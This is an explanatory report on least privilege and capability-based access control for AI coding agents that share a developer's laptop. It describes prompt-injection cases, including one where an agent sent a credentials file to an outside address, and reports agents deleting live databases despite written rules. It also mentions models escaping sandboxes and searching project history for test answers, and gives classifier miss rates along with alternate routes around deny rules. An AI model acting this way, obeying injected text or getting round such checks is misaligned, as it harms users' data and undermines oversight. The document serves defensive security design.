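# Least privilege and capability-based access control for software agents that share one machine

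## What is a software agent, and what decides what a program may do?

Access control determines which people and programs may read, change or use a computer's resources. Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. One way to follow this rule is capability-based access control, in which a program can reach a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that resource. Researchers developed both ideas in the 1960s and 1970s for machines that many people shared. The same questions about access now arise on one person's laptop, because several software agents may be running there at once.

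In this report, a software agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents in nearly the same way, as models that act on a person's behalf by repeatedly calling tools.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command itself. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how other code does this for the model. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as a file path. Other code performs the operation and sends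 the result back to the model as text. The model's next output may contain another tool call.

That other code is the harness, the ordinary program around the model that runs its tool calls, applies permission rules and starts other agents. Claude Code, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as an assistant that runs in the terminal, is a harness with a Claude model inside it. OpenAI's Codex CLI has the same structure. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a program that queries the model, executes the tool call it returns, appends the output to the prompt and repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same program, but it helps to distinguish the two when discussing access, because the model can only propose actions, which the harness then carries out.

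Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a small job, a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first outputs a tool call to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. The model then outputs calls to read auth.ts and its test file. With both files in its input, it outputs calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, which now pass. Its fourth output is plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop. A larger job can take dozens of calls.

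Some tools, such as the web search and page fetching that Anthropic offers developers, run on the provider's own servers, so limiting a laptop's network connection does not limit what they fetch. Shell commands and file edits run wherever the harness's owner has chosen, which for a coding agent is often the user's own machine. Codex's default shell tool, for example, starts new processes there.

An agent can also use a tool call to start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. Anthropic gives several reasons for using subagents. They keep the logs and search results of a side task out of the main conversation, where space is limited. A subagent can also have narrower instructions, a cheaper model or fewer tools; Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for example, searches a codebase without the tools for writing and editing files. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents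 in Claude Code* also recommends running side tasks in parallel subagents to save time. People also start several agents themselves, or have one agent lead a team whose members can message one another directly.

These agents tend to share a computer because it already has the project and the build tools, tests and logins they need. A developer can give each agent its own directory and branch (a separate line of changes to the project) so that the agents do not overwrite one another's edits.

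Suppose a team of four agents runs on a developer's laptop. A reader fetches web pages and issue reports, an editor changes source files, a tester runs the tests, and a publisher pushes a branch to the code host, the online service that stores the project. All four run under the developer's user account.

### From a tool call to the kernel's yes or no

The harness is a program, and so is each command it runs. A process is a running program. It has its own memory, and the operating system records a few facts about it, including its user account, an identity on the machine that stands for a person or a service. By default, a process passes its account to any process it starts, so a test runner that the harness launches also runs under the developer's account.

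A process normally has no direct access to the disk or the network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls both. To use them, a process makes a system call, a request that hands control to the kernel until the kernel returns an answer. The model's request to read auth.ts goes through a system call too. The steps on Linux or macOS, somewhat simplified, are as follows.

1. The harness turns the tool call into a system call to open the file, giving the path and the kind of access it wants, here reading.
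2. The processor stops running the harness's code and switches to the kernel's.
3. The kernel looks up the account of the calling process in its own records. The process has no chance to claim a different one in the request.
4. The kernel follows the path one directory at a time, checking that the account may pass through each, until it reaches the file's record. The record lists the file's owner, a group of accounts, and what the owner, the group and everyone else may do.
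5. The kernel picks the entry that fits the account and compares it with the access requested.
6. If the entry allows reading, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the process uses for its later reads. If not, the kernel returns an error, "permission denied", and the process gets none of the file's contents.

In this check, the kernel compares an account with a file's record. It uses no information about the model and has no record of the prompt, which worker requested the file, or why. A developer's account can usually open far more files than one task requires.

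A refusal does not stop the agent. The harness returns the error as the result of the tool call, and the loop continues. Anthropic says that when the harness itself denies a call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a limit covers only the obvious route to a file, the agent may therefore look for another.

### Three principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They drew the principles from experience, because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. The principles were still being taught in 2017, when Levchenko included the original page in *Principles*, a set of university course slides. Three of the eight apply directly to agents.

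Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The tester only runs tests, so it gets no password for the code host. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principle to limit damage from accidents as much as from attacks. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. The principle is harder to apply to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an analyst can read a conventional app's code to see which permissions it needs, whereas an agent starts from a request in ordinary language, and the request can change halfway through.

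Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. If nobody considered a folder when setting up the editor, the editor cannot open it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in granting access tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in prohibiting access tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

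Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. If the harness stops the reader from opening a password file with its file-reading tool, the system must also block a shell command that would print the same file. A gap can arise in Codex, which runs its shell tool in a sandbox, a limit enforced by the operating system on the files and networks a process can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to provide their own guardrails.

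The same principle requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. Ordinary Linux file permissions have both weaknesses when used for a team of agents. The kernel checks a file's permissions when a process opens the file but not at each read, so the process can keep reading after the owner has withdrawn access. The check also depends on the account, which all four workers share, so it does not distinguish between them.

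### Permission, authority and "capability"

A permission is an access right that a program holds directly. A program's authority covers every effect it can cause, whether directly or through other programs. Suppose the reader agent cannot write to the source folder but can send messages to the editor agent, which can write there. If the reader asks for a new line in a file and the editor adds it, the reader had the authority to change the file without having permission to write to it.

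Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem with a user they named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara has any way to reach a certain file, they wrote, one must check more than his present access. He may be able to change the rule that determines who can open the file, or to change who may change that rule, and so on. Agents can also gain access indirectly through requests to one another. This route is less predictable, since the editor's model may refuse a request that looks odd. Anyone setting limits should still count the reader as able to change the file, because the editor needs to accept only one such request.

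"Capability" has three separate meanings in this field. AI companies use it for a model's skill, as when Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that potential damage grows as capabilities and access expand. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object named on it. The third meaning comes from Linux, which divides the powers of root, the administrator account that bypasses most permission checks, into pieces called capabilities. A program can then be allowed to set the system clock, for example, without receiving the rest of root's powers.

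In capability-based access control, a capability is a ticket that lets the program holding it use a particular resource. The number of capabilities a program holds is separate from its skill, so a trivial script may hold dozens even when a highly skilled model holds none.

### Where the harm comes from

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in something it reads as if that text were an instruction. For example, an agent working for a developer might fetch an issue report whose last paragraph tells any AI system to copy the developer's passwords into a reply. The developer's request and the stranger's paragraph both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either.

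Developers cannot simply switch this behaviour off, because useful work depends on it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise one issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. The agent has changed its task because of something it read, and most users would be pleased. Christodorescu and colleagues say an attack differs in where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the task. They add that current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

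Training makes models more resistant to attacks, but not immune. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier models, succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure matters more here because a stranger who can post one issue report can usually post many.

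In Anthropic's classification, harm can start with an outside attacker, the user or the model itself. Attackers may use prompt injection, or they may attack the harness and the software around it by conventional means. A malicious or careless user may tell the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command. The model may also take a harmful step that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and look through a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Greater skill does not clearly reduce the risk from the model, because stronger models misread situations less often but are better at finding a way around a restriction.

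The sources can also combine. In February 2026, during an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the file holding the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service (the keys that prove a caller's identity) and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the text, a careless user supplied it, and the model treated it as the user's own request, with nothing suspicious that its training could detect. A test of one prompt at one company does not establish a general failure rate, but it supports Anthropic's conclusion that the remedy was to put the credentials file out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing message.

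Such limits apply no matter who is at fault, because the kernel's check does not depend on anyone's intentions. They do not prevent an agent from doing harm with the access it keeps. For example, the editor must be able to write source files, so it can also ruin them.

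## What does an agent inherit from the account that starts it?

When a developer starts a harness from a terminal, the new process runs under the developer's account, as does every command it later starts. The developer does not give it a list of files or services it may use, so an agent's access depends on how the operating system creates processes and on everything the developer has stored on the laptop or logged in to.

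### What a new process receives

On Linux and macOS, starting a program usually takes two system calls. A process (the parent) calls fork to make a near-copy of itself (the child). The child then calls exec, which replaces its program with another, such as a test runner, but keeps most of what the kernel has recorded about the process.

An agent inherits the user ID of the account that starts it, a number that identifies the account, and the IDs of any groups the account belongs to. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* describes how a child process gets copies of its parent's IDs. These IDs normally stay the same when the process switches to a new program through exec. The main exception is a program whose file is marked so that the kernel runs it under the file owner's ID. One such program is sudo, which runs commands as root and normally asks for a password first. If a developer has turned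 off the password prompt to save time, an agent running under that developer's account can also run commands as root.

Group memberships can matter as much as the account itself. Many developers on Linux add themselves to the docker group so they can start containers, which are isolated environments for programs, without typing a password. In the usual set-up, the service that starts containers runs as root and can make any folder on the machine available inside one. A process in the docker group can therefore read and change almost any file on the laptop, including files the developer's own account cannot open.

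The child also gets environment variables, which are named pieces of text that programs use for settings and often for credentials. *Your coding agent has your keys*, an essay by a software developer, describes someone who sets a variable containing a GitHub token in a terminal and then starts an agent there. The agent inherits the token, and each test runner or package manager it starts can inherit it too. A parent can supply a different set of variables, but if it doesn't, the new program gets the parent's set, according to *exec(3p)* in the Linux man-pages.

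A flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside an editor, exposed these variables to programs the developer had not approved. According to GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, the assistant used to start any helper program listed in a project's configuration file without asking the developer. Researchers at the security company Wiz showed that a helper started this way inherited the developer's live keys to Amazon's cloud. Their demonstration used the keys to look up the account's identity and sent the result to an outside server. The developer only had to open a malicious project for the attack to work, and no model had to be misled. Amazon has since added the missing consent step.

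Agents can also expose inherited variables themselves. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested an agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, with five tools that included a shell. When the environment contained secrets, they appeared in the agent's output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. When Goel removed them, none leaked in ten further runs. An agent cannot print a variable it never received, so the more useful result is that the agent completed its task in all twenty runs and therefore did not need the secrets. Goel used one model and an artificial scenario, and does not offer the figures as an estimate of how often such leaks happen in practice.

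A child process can also inherit open files. Its copy of a file descriptor shares its position in the file with the parent's copy (Linux man-pages, *fork(2)*). The descriptor stays open through exec unless a program has marked it to close (Linux man-pages, *EXECVE(2)*). The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, so a child can read through an inherited descriptor even if its own account could not have opened the file. Many programming languages now mark descriptors to close on exec by default, so accidental leaks of this kind are less common than leaks through the environment.

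The child also starts in its parent's working directory, the folder from which the system interprets short file names such as auth.ts. Starting an agent in a project folder does not confine it there, because a process can use a full path to reach any other folder its account can access. Giving each worker its own copy of the project keeps their edits apart, but each can still open the others' copies.

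### What the account opens

A process running under the developer's user ID can access almost everything in the developer's home directory, including projects, documents, and the settings and saved logins of most programs the developer uses. macOS also asks the user before a program opens a few places, such as the Documents folder. If the developer has already given the terminal access, that permission generally covers programs started from it, including a harness.

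Credentials are scattered through files in the home directory, many of them plain text. *Your coding agent has your keys* lists the private SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines and often to push code, credential files for cloud services, login files for the GitHub command-line tool, and the .env files in which projects keep passwords and tokens. GitGuardian adds shell history, which can contain any password typed as part of a command, and the configuration files of the agents' own tools.

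GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages. That is an average of nearly five per machine, but 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software, so the average for a developer's laptop could be higher or lower.

A passphrase on an SSH key file gives limited protection, because most people load the key into ssh-agent to avoid typing the passphrase each time. This small program, which is unrelated to AI agents, keeps keys in memory and uses them to answer login challenges. Other programs reach it through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file, and find the socket's path in an environment variable. OpenSSH's *SSH-AGENT(1)* describes the socket as "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". By default, ssh-agent keeps each key until someone removes it or the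 program exits. Removing the variable from an AI agent's environment does not block access to the socket, because the default socket is in a known folder under the home directory, where any process with the same account can look for it.

A developer's login to a code host may allow much more than the task it was set up for. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 work screenshots, belonging to 343 organisations, in public GitHub repositories. Developers had asked their agents to show reviewers that a visual change worked. GitHub's command-line tool offered no way to attach an image to a change in a private project, so the agents put the images in public repositories, sometimes creating new ones. Nobody had attacked the agents; the logins they inherited also allowed them to publish publicly. In 93%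 of cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the repository was under the developer's own username. At one large manufacturer, the security team therefore missed a set of exposed billing records, because the images were outside the company's GitHub organisation.

The home directory also contains browser profiles. When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends with later requests to keep the person logged in. Firefox stores its cookies in an ordinary file, and a program that copied them could act as the developer on many sites without a password or a second login step. Chrome on macOS encrypts its cookies with a key from the system's password store, which normally asks the user before releasing the key to another program.

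Some local services do not check the user ID. Developers often run databases and test servers on their laptops without passwords, assuming that only their own programs can connect. An agent's commands run on the same laptop, so they can connect too. Anthropic received reports of flaws in how Claude Code handled input before the user had agreed to trust a project. It then advised developers of similar products to treat services that listen for local connections with the same suspicion as requests from the internet.

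Processes can also normally make outgoing connections to any address unless a firewall or other control stops them, so an agent that has read a credentials file can send the file's contents anywhere.

### Access by name

Nearly all the access an agent inherits is ambient authority, which a program gets from the account it runs under and can use just by naming a resource. For example, Amazon's command-line tool stores its keys in the home directory, at ~/.aws/credentials. That path identifies the file but doesn't grant permission to open it. The kernel grants permission based on the account of the process that makes the request.

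An attacker can exploit the access an agent inherits from its account because the names of sensitive files are public knowledge. The file that holds Amazon Web Services keys has the same path on most developers' machines, so a stranger can put that path in an issue report without knowing anything about the laptop on which an agent will read it. If the agent follows the stranger's instruction to open the file, it uses the account's permissions, which the stranger doesn't have.

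Ambient authority also grows while an agent is running. An agent started on Monday has a copy of Monday's environment variables, but it can read the current contents of any file it opens. If the developer logs in to a new cloud service on Tuesday and the login is saved in the home directory, Monday's agent can use it immediately. The developer may not realize that the new login affects the agent.

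Unlike the account's permissions, an inherited file descriptor gives an agent access to only one open file. Most programs find their files by name, however, so most of an agent's access comes from the account that starts it.

### What the workers can do to one another

User accounts were designed to protect people sharing a machine from one another. They do little to protect one person's programs from each other, so any of the four workers can overwrite a file that another is using, such as the tester's results or the publisher's settings.

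The workers can also interfere with each other's running processes. Linux uses user IDs to decide who may send a signal, a short message that can stop a process, so the tester could stop the publisher halfway through a push. Linux also uses the account's ID to check resource limits, according to the Linux man-pages. A faulty test that starts thousands of processes could use up the account's allowance and leave the other three workers unable to run commands.

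One process can sometimes inspect another's memory, as a debugger does, and find passwords or tokens there. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes an optional part of Linux that limits this, and names web browsers and SSH sessions among the programs at risk. Yama has four settings:

- At 0, a process can attach to any other process under the same account, unless the target has opted out or has run with special privileges.
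- At 1, it can attach only to its own descendants or to a process that has named it as a permitted debugger.
- At 2, only a process with a particular administrative privilege can attach.
- At 3, no process can attach, and nobody can change the setting while the system is running.

Yama's setting 1 would stop the reader's commands from accessing the memory of a separately started publisher, but not from reading its environment variables. Linux exposes the variables a process started with in a file that other processes under the same account can normally read, and Yama does not restrict access to that file. The reader could therefore normally read a token even if it were set only in the publisher's environment.

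The ssh-agent program opts out of memory inspection even at Yama's setting 0. This prevents other processes from copying the key out of its memory, but any process that can reach its socket can still use ssh-agent to answer a login challenge. If a harness runs several workers inside one process, they share that process's memory, and Yama's settings do not separate them.

### Four workers with the same access

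In each cell of the table, the first word shows whether a worker in the example team needs the access, and the second shows whether the worker has it. The entries apply when every worker has a shell tool and the developer is logged in to the code host and a cloud service.

| Access | Reader (needs / has) | Editor (needs / has) | Tester (needs / has) | Publisher (needs / has) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
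| Fetch web pages | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Read the project's files | no / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Change source files | no / yes | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Run the tests | no / yes | no / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Push to the code host | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes | yes / yes |
| Use the cloud login | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
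| Read the browser profile | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Read the rest of the home directory | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |

The four workers in the table need different access, but they all have the same access. The team needs only 7 of the 32 combinations of worker and access, but it has all 32. Giving each worker a different name and instructions changes which operations its model is likely to attempt, but the kernel still applies the same account's permissions to every request.

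The reader agent has the worst mismatch between the access it inherits and the access it needs. It needs only the web, and it is the agent most exposed to text from strangers. An attacker who misleads it with a prompt injection can therefore reach the cloud login and push to the code host, though its job requires neither. A harness can reduce the mismatch somewhat by giving a subagent fewer tools.

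### What agents have done with inherited access

In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, Claude sent out the file ~/.aws/credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Claude did not have to bypass any protection to read the file, because the employee's account already had permission. The prompt also told Claude to encode the contents before sending them. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have carried out the same script.

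All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not show how many prompts a researcher would have to try before finding one that works. There was also no comparison with an agent that lacked access to the file, though such an agent could not have read the file and sent its contents.

An agent can also expose credentials when nobody is trying to steal them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case found by NordLayer, a security software company. A test engineer had asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file containing a token for GitLab, a code host. The same file held production passwords, a token for a personnel system and credentials for a business-data service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it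 printed all the computer's environment variables and exposed more credentials.

Each time the assistant read the file, it sent the contents to an outside AI service, so reading the file was enough to leak it. The assistant needed only one token, but ordinary file permissions apply to a whole file, so it had access to every secret in the same file. NordLayer found the incident with a product it sells for monitoring AI use. The report doesn't give the number of sessions examined, so it provides little evidence of how common such cases are.

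*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) describes an online survey by 1Password, a company that makes password managers. The respondents, surveyed between 26 May and 3 June 2026, were 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers. Seventy-one per cent said AI agents had access to sensitive data, and the survey put the share of organisations where agents reached unapproved data at 41%. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended. Thirty per cent of all respondents kept secrets in environment files like the one in the NordLayer case.

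These figures are self-reported, and 71% of respondents said there were gaps in their view of which agents were using credentials, so the 41% figure in particular must be partly guesswork. 1Password also has a commercial interest in the answers. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* notes that the company is building a product that issues credentials to agents. The survey covers company agents in general, not only those that run on laptops. It is reasonable evidence that broad and lasting access is common in larger American firms, but much weaker evidence about how often that access causes harm.

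### The case for inheritance

A large practical advantage of inheritance is that it needs no setup. The agent can use the compilers, package managers and logins that already work for the developer, and do almost anything the developer could do from the same terminal. Anthropic argues that coding agents are of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network. A task's needs are also hard to list in advance. An agent fixing a failing test may have to read a log outside the project folder or download a missing package, and each denied request can stop the work until the developer returns.

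In a separate scenario, Goel restricted the tools available to the agent. This ended its unnecessary use of the shell, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 70% to 60%. With ten runs in each condition, that is a difference of one run, which could easily be chance. Still, access restrictions can break legitimate work, and a developer notices a broken task much sooner than an unused permission.

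Developers have long run other people's code under their own accounts. Anthropic notes that a typical Claude Code user installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. This suggests that agents are not a wholly new danger, but it doesn't justify leaving the access as it is, because Shai-Hulud 2 collected thousands of secrets from machines where ordinary packages ran with inherited access. An agent adds another way in, since an attacker may only have to get it to read some text.

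Some of the access an agent inherits from the account is more useful than the rest. An agent working on source code benefits greatly from the project's files and build tools, but usually gets nothing from the browser profile. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user with the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

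## How does forbidding an action differ from never granting the means?

A developer can limit what an agent does by forbidding some actions, or by starting the agent without the access those actions need. Suppose the developer wants to make sure that the tester never pushes code to the code host. These are five common methods, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. A written instruction: the developer adds "never push to the code host" to the tester's prompt.
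2. A deny rule: the harness compares each command the model proposes with a list of forbidden patterns, and refuses any command that begins with "git push".
3. An approval prompt: the harness shows the developer each command and waits for a yes or a no.
4. A classifier: a second model reads the developer's request and the proposed command, then allows or blocks the command.
5. Absence of the means: the tester's processes have no login for the code host and no network connection to it.

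If an instruction, rule, prompt or classifier is all that prevents the tester from pushing, the tester still has a working login, so that safeguard has to stop every attempt. Without a login, any attempt to push fails, whether or not anyone notices it.

The ranking is approximate. A careful person may catch things that a classifier misses. A deny rule always blocks a command that matches its pattern, but a classifier may let it through.

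### Written instructions

A written instruction makes a model less likely to do something but cannot rule it out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even training a model never to take some action gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on what the model reads. Similarly, they note that if a model decides on access requests and refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can look for requests that fall in the other 1%.

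In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, despite written safety rules. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was working on a test copy of the software when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting some stored data. It found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. The data turned out to be the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

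HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that, after the deletion, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said these matched Cursor's built-in instructions and his project's own rules. Read literally, the git rule did not cover this deletion, which was a web request to Railway. The agent also wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Live Science notes that models generate such apologies from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so the statement is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

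Railway's own account supports the more important details. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it, but its website did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment should have made the deletion fail, whatever the agent decided. Railway recovered the data and now delays deletions requested by programs by 48 hours, as its website already did for deletions requested by people.

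An earlier case involved a much plainer instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for his business community, SaaStr, with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything, then deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives. It could do so because the app used the same database for testing and for real data. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. By default, the agent can now access only the development database.

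### Rules that match command text

A deny rule is ordinary code, so it produces the same result every time for the same command. But it checks the command's text before the command runs, and what the command does also depends on things outside that text, such as the contents of a script it runs or the settings a program loads. For instance, the tester's command to run the tests executes whatever code is in the test files, and the editor can change those files.

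An agent can produce most effects in several ways. It might read a file with the harness's file-reading tool, the shell, a script it has just written, or a build tool that reads files as part of its work. A rule blocks only the routes its author thought of. If there are five routes to a password file and the rules close four of them, the agent can still read the whole file. It may find the fifth without hostile intent, by trying another route after each refusal.

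NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why a better list of patterns does not solve this. A harness can inspect a tool call before running it, but it cannot monitor or control any process the command then starts. Attackers often exploit this by calling a restricted tool through an approved one.

The kernel checks later, when a process tries to open a file or a connection. The same check covers shell commands, scripts and build tools, because they all have to go through the kernel to do this. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, which describes limits on shell commands run by Claude Code, says the operating system's boundary holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

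*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples of commands that did more than their names suggested. In one, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a program called "tool", which also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The user had requested exactly the command that ran in each case, and the classifier in Claude Code allowed both.

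The remedy in *Shall We Approve?* is a sandbox that produces a short report of what a command changes, which a model reads before deciding whether to allow it. In the deployment example, the report showed the source file's contents disappearing, so the model blocked the command and the agent copied the files itself. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

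A kernel check might not have prevented either loss. An agent that edits a project needs write access to the project's files, and the kernel cannot distinguish a useful edit from a destructive one. Kernel checks are better at blocking access to resources the agent has no reason to use.

### Approval prompts and attention

An approval prompt relies on a person to judge each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

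Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment described in the same article provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

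The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic was also using the study to support a product that replaces approval prompts. Even so, the testers' refusal rate was 13.6%, so developers could do much better and still miss many dangerous commands.

People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan takes longer to read, but it gives the user more context than a single command.

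Asking for approval less often can reduce fatigue. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands could run inside the boundary without approval. NVIDIA recommends asking for new approval each time an agent needs an exception to the boundary, since an attacker could exploit a saved approval. This is practical only if exceptions are rare, because prompts every few minutes will bring the fatigue back.

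### A classifier in place of the person

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. As Anthropic describes it, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. A fast first stage either allows an action or flags it, and a slower second stage reconsiders flagged actions with more reasoning.

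Anthropic tested this design on three sets of actions. One set contained overeager actions from real sessions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, an agent deleted branches on the code host after a vague request to clean up.

| Type of error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an ordinary action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
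| Misses a real overeager action | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses an artificial attempt to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying to use, but it also misses more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate because blocking 8.5% of ordinary actions would constantly interrupt useful work.

The results also vary with the test. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did. In a separate test with attacks designed to evade auto mode, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Each figure depends on which dangerous actions the test included, so none is a general failure rate.

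Suppose an agent attempts ten overeager actions, each with a 17% chance of getting past the classifier. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. However, the 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Over that range, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is between 61% and 97%.

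Misses within a session are probably not independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A vague request stays in the conversation, so it could cause several misses. Misses would then cluster in some sessions, which lowers the chance that a given session has at least one. In the extreme case where the classifier makes the same decision on all ten actions, the chance of at least one getting through is 17%, compared with 84% if the decisions were independent.

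Auto mode also stops relying on the classifier after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so an agent may not get ten attempts. But the risk could rise if the agent changes its later attempts to avoid whatever triggered the earlier blocks. The 84% mainly illustrates how a modest miss rate becomes a large risk over repeated attempts.

Relying on the user's apparent consent creates another weakness. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode by getting the agent to propose particular tool calls. When the researchers put the instruction for a call in the user's own input, auto mode allowed every call. This was a check on their method, not a full experiment, but it fits Anthropic's February exercise, in which an employee pasted in an attacker's text. Anthropic has since described "hard denies", including sending secrets to outside services, that the classifier should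 block even when the user asks, though it still has to recognise such an action.

The results are better against prompt injection in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 such attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the same models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test barely measures how much the classifier added.

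Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a list leaves open

If a developer gives an agent a list of forbidden actions, the agent can still do everything else its account can do. If the developer instead starts the agent with no access and grants it specific permissions, the agent can do only what those permissions allow.

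Suppose an account can open 1,000 files, and an editor running under it needs 12 of them. If the developer writes a deny list of 20 sensitive files, none of which the editor needs, the editor can still open 968 files it has no use for. If the developer instead grants it only the 12 files, it can't open any others. To get the same result with a deny list, the developer would have to identify and deny all 988 other files.

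The gap also widens over time. If the developer installs a new program and logs in to another service, adding 50 files to the account, A grows from 1,000 to 1,050. Unless someone updates the deny list, the number of files the editor can reach but doesn't need rises from 968 to 1,018, while under the grant it stays at zero. Someone therefore has to review the deny list whenever anything else on the laptop changes, and the person making the change may not know the list exists.

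The subtraction also overstates how much deny rules block, because it assumes that the list removes everything in D. If a rule matches command text and misses one route to a forbidden file, the agent can reach that file too.

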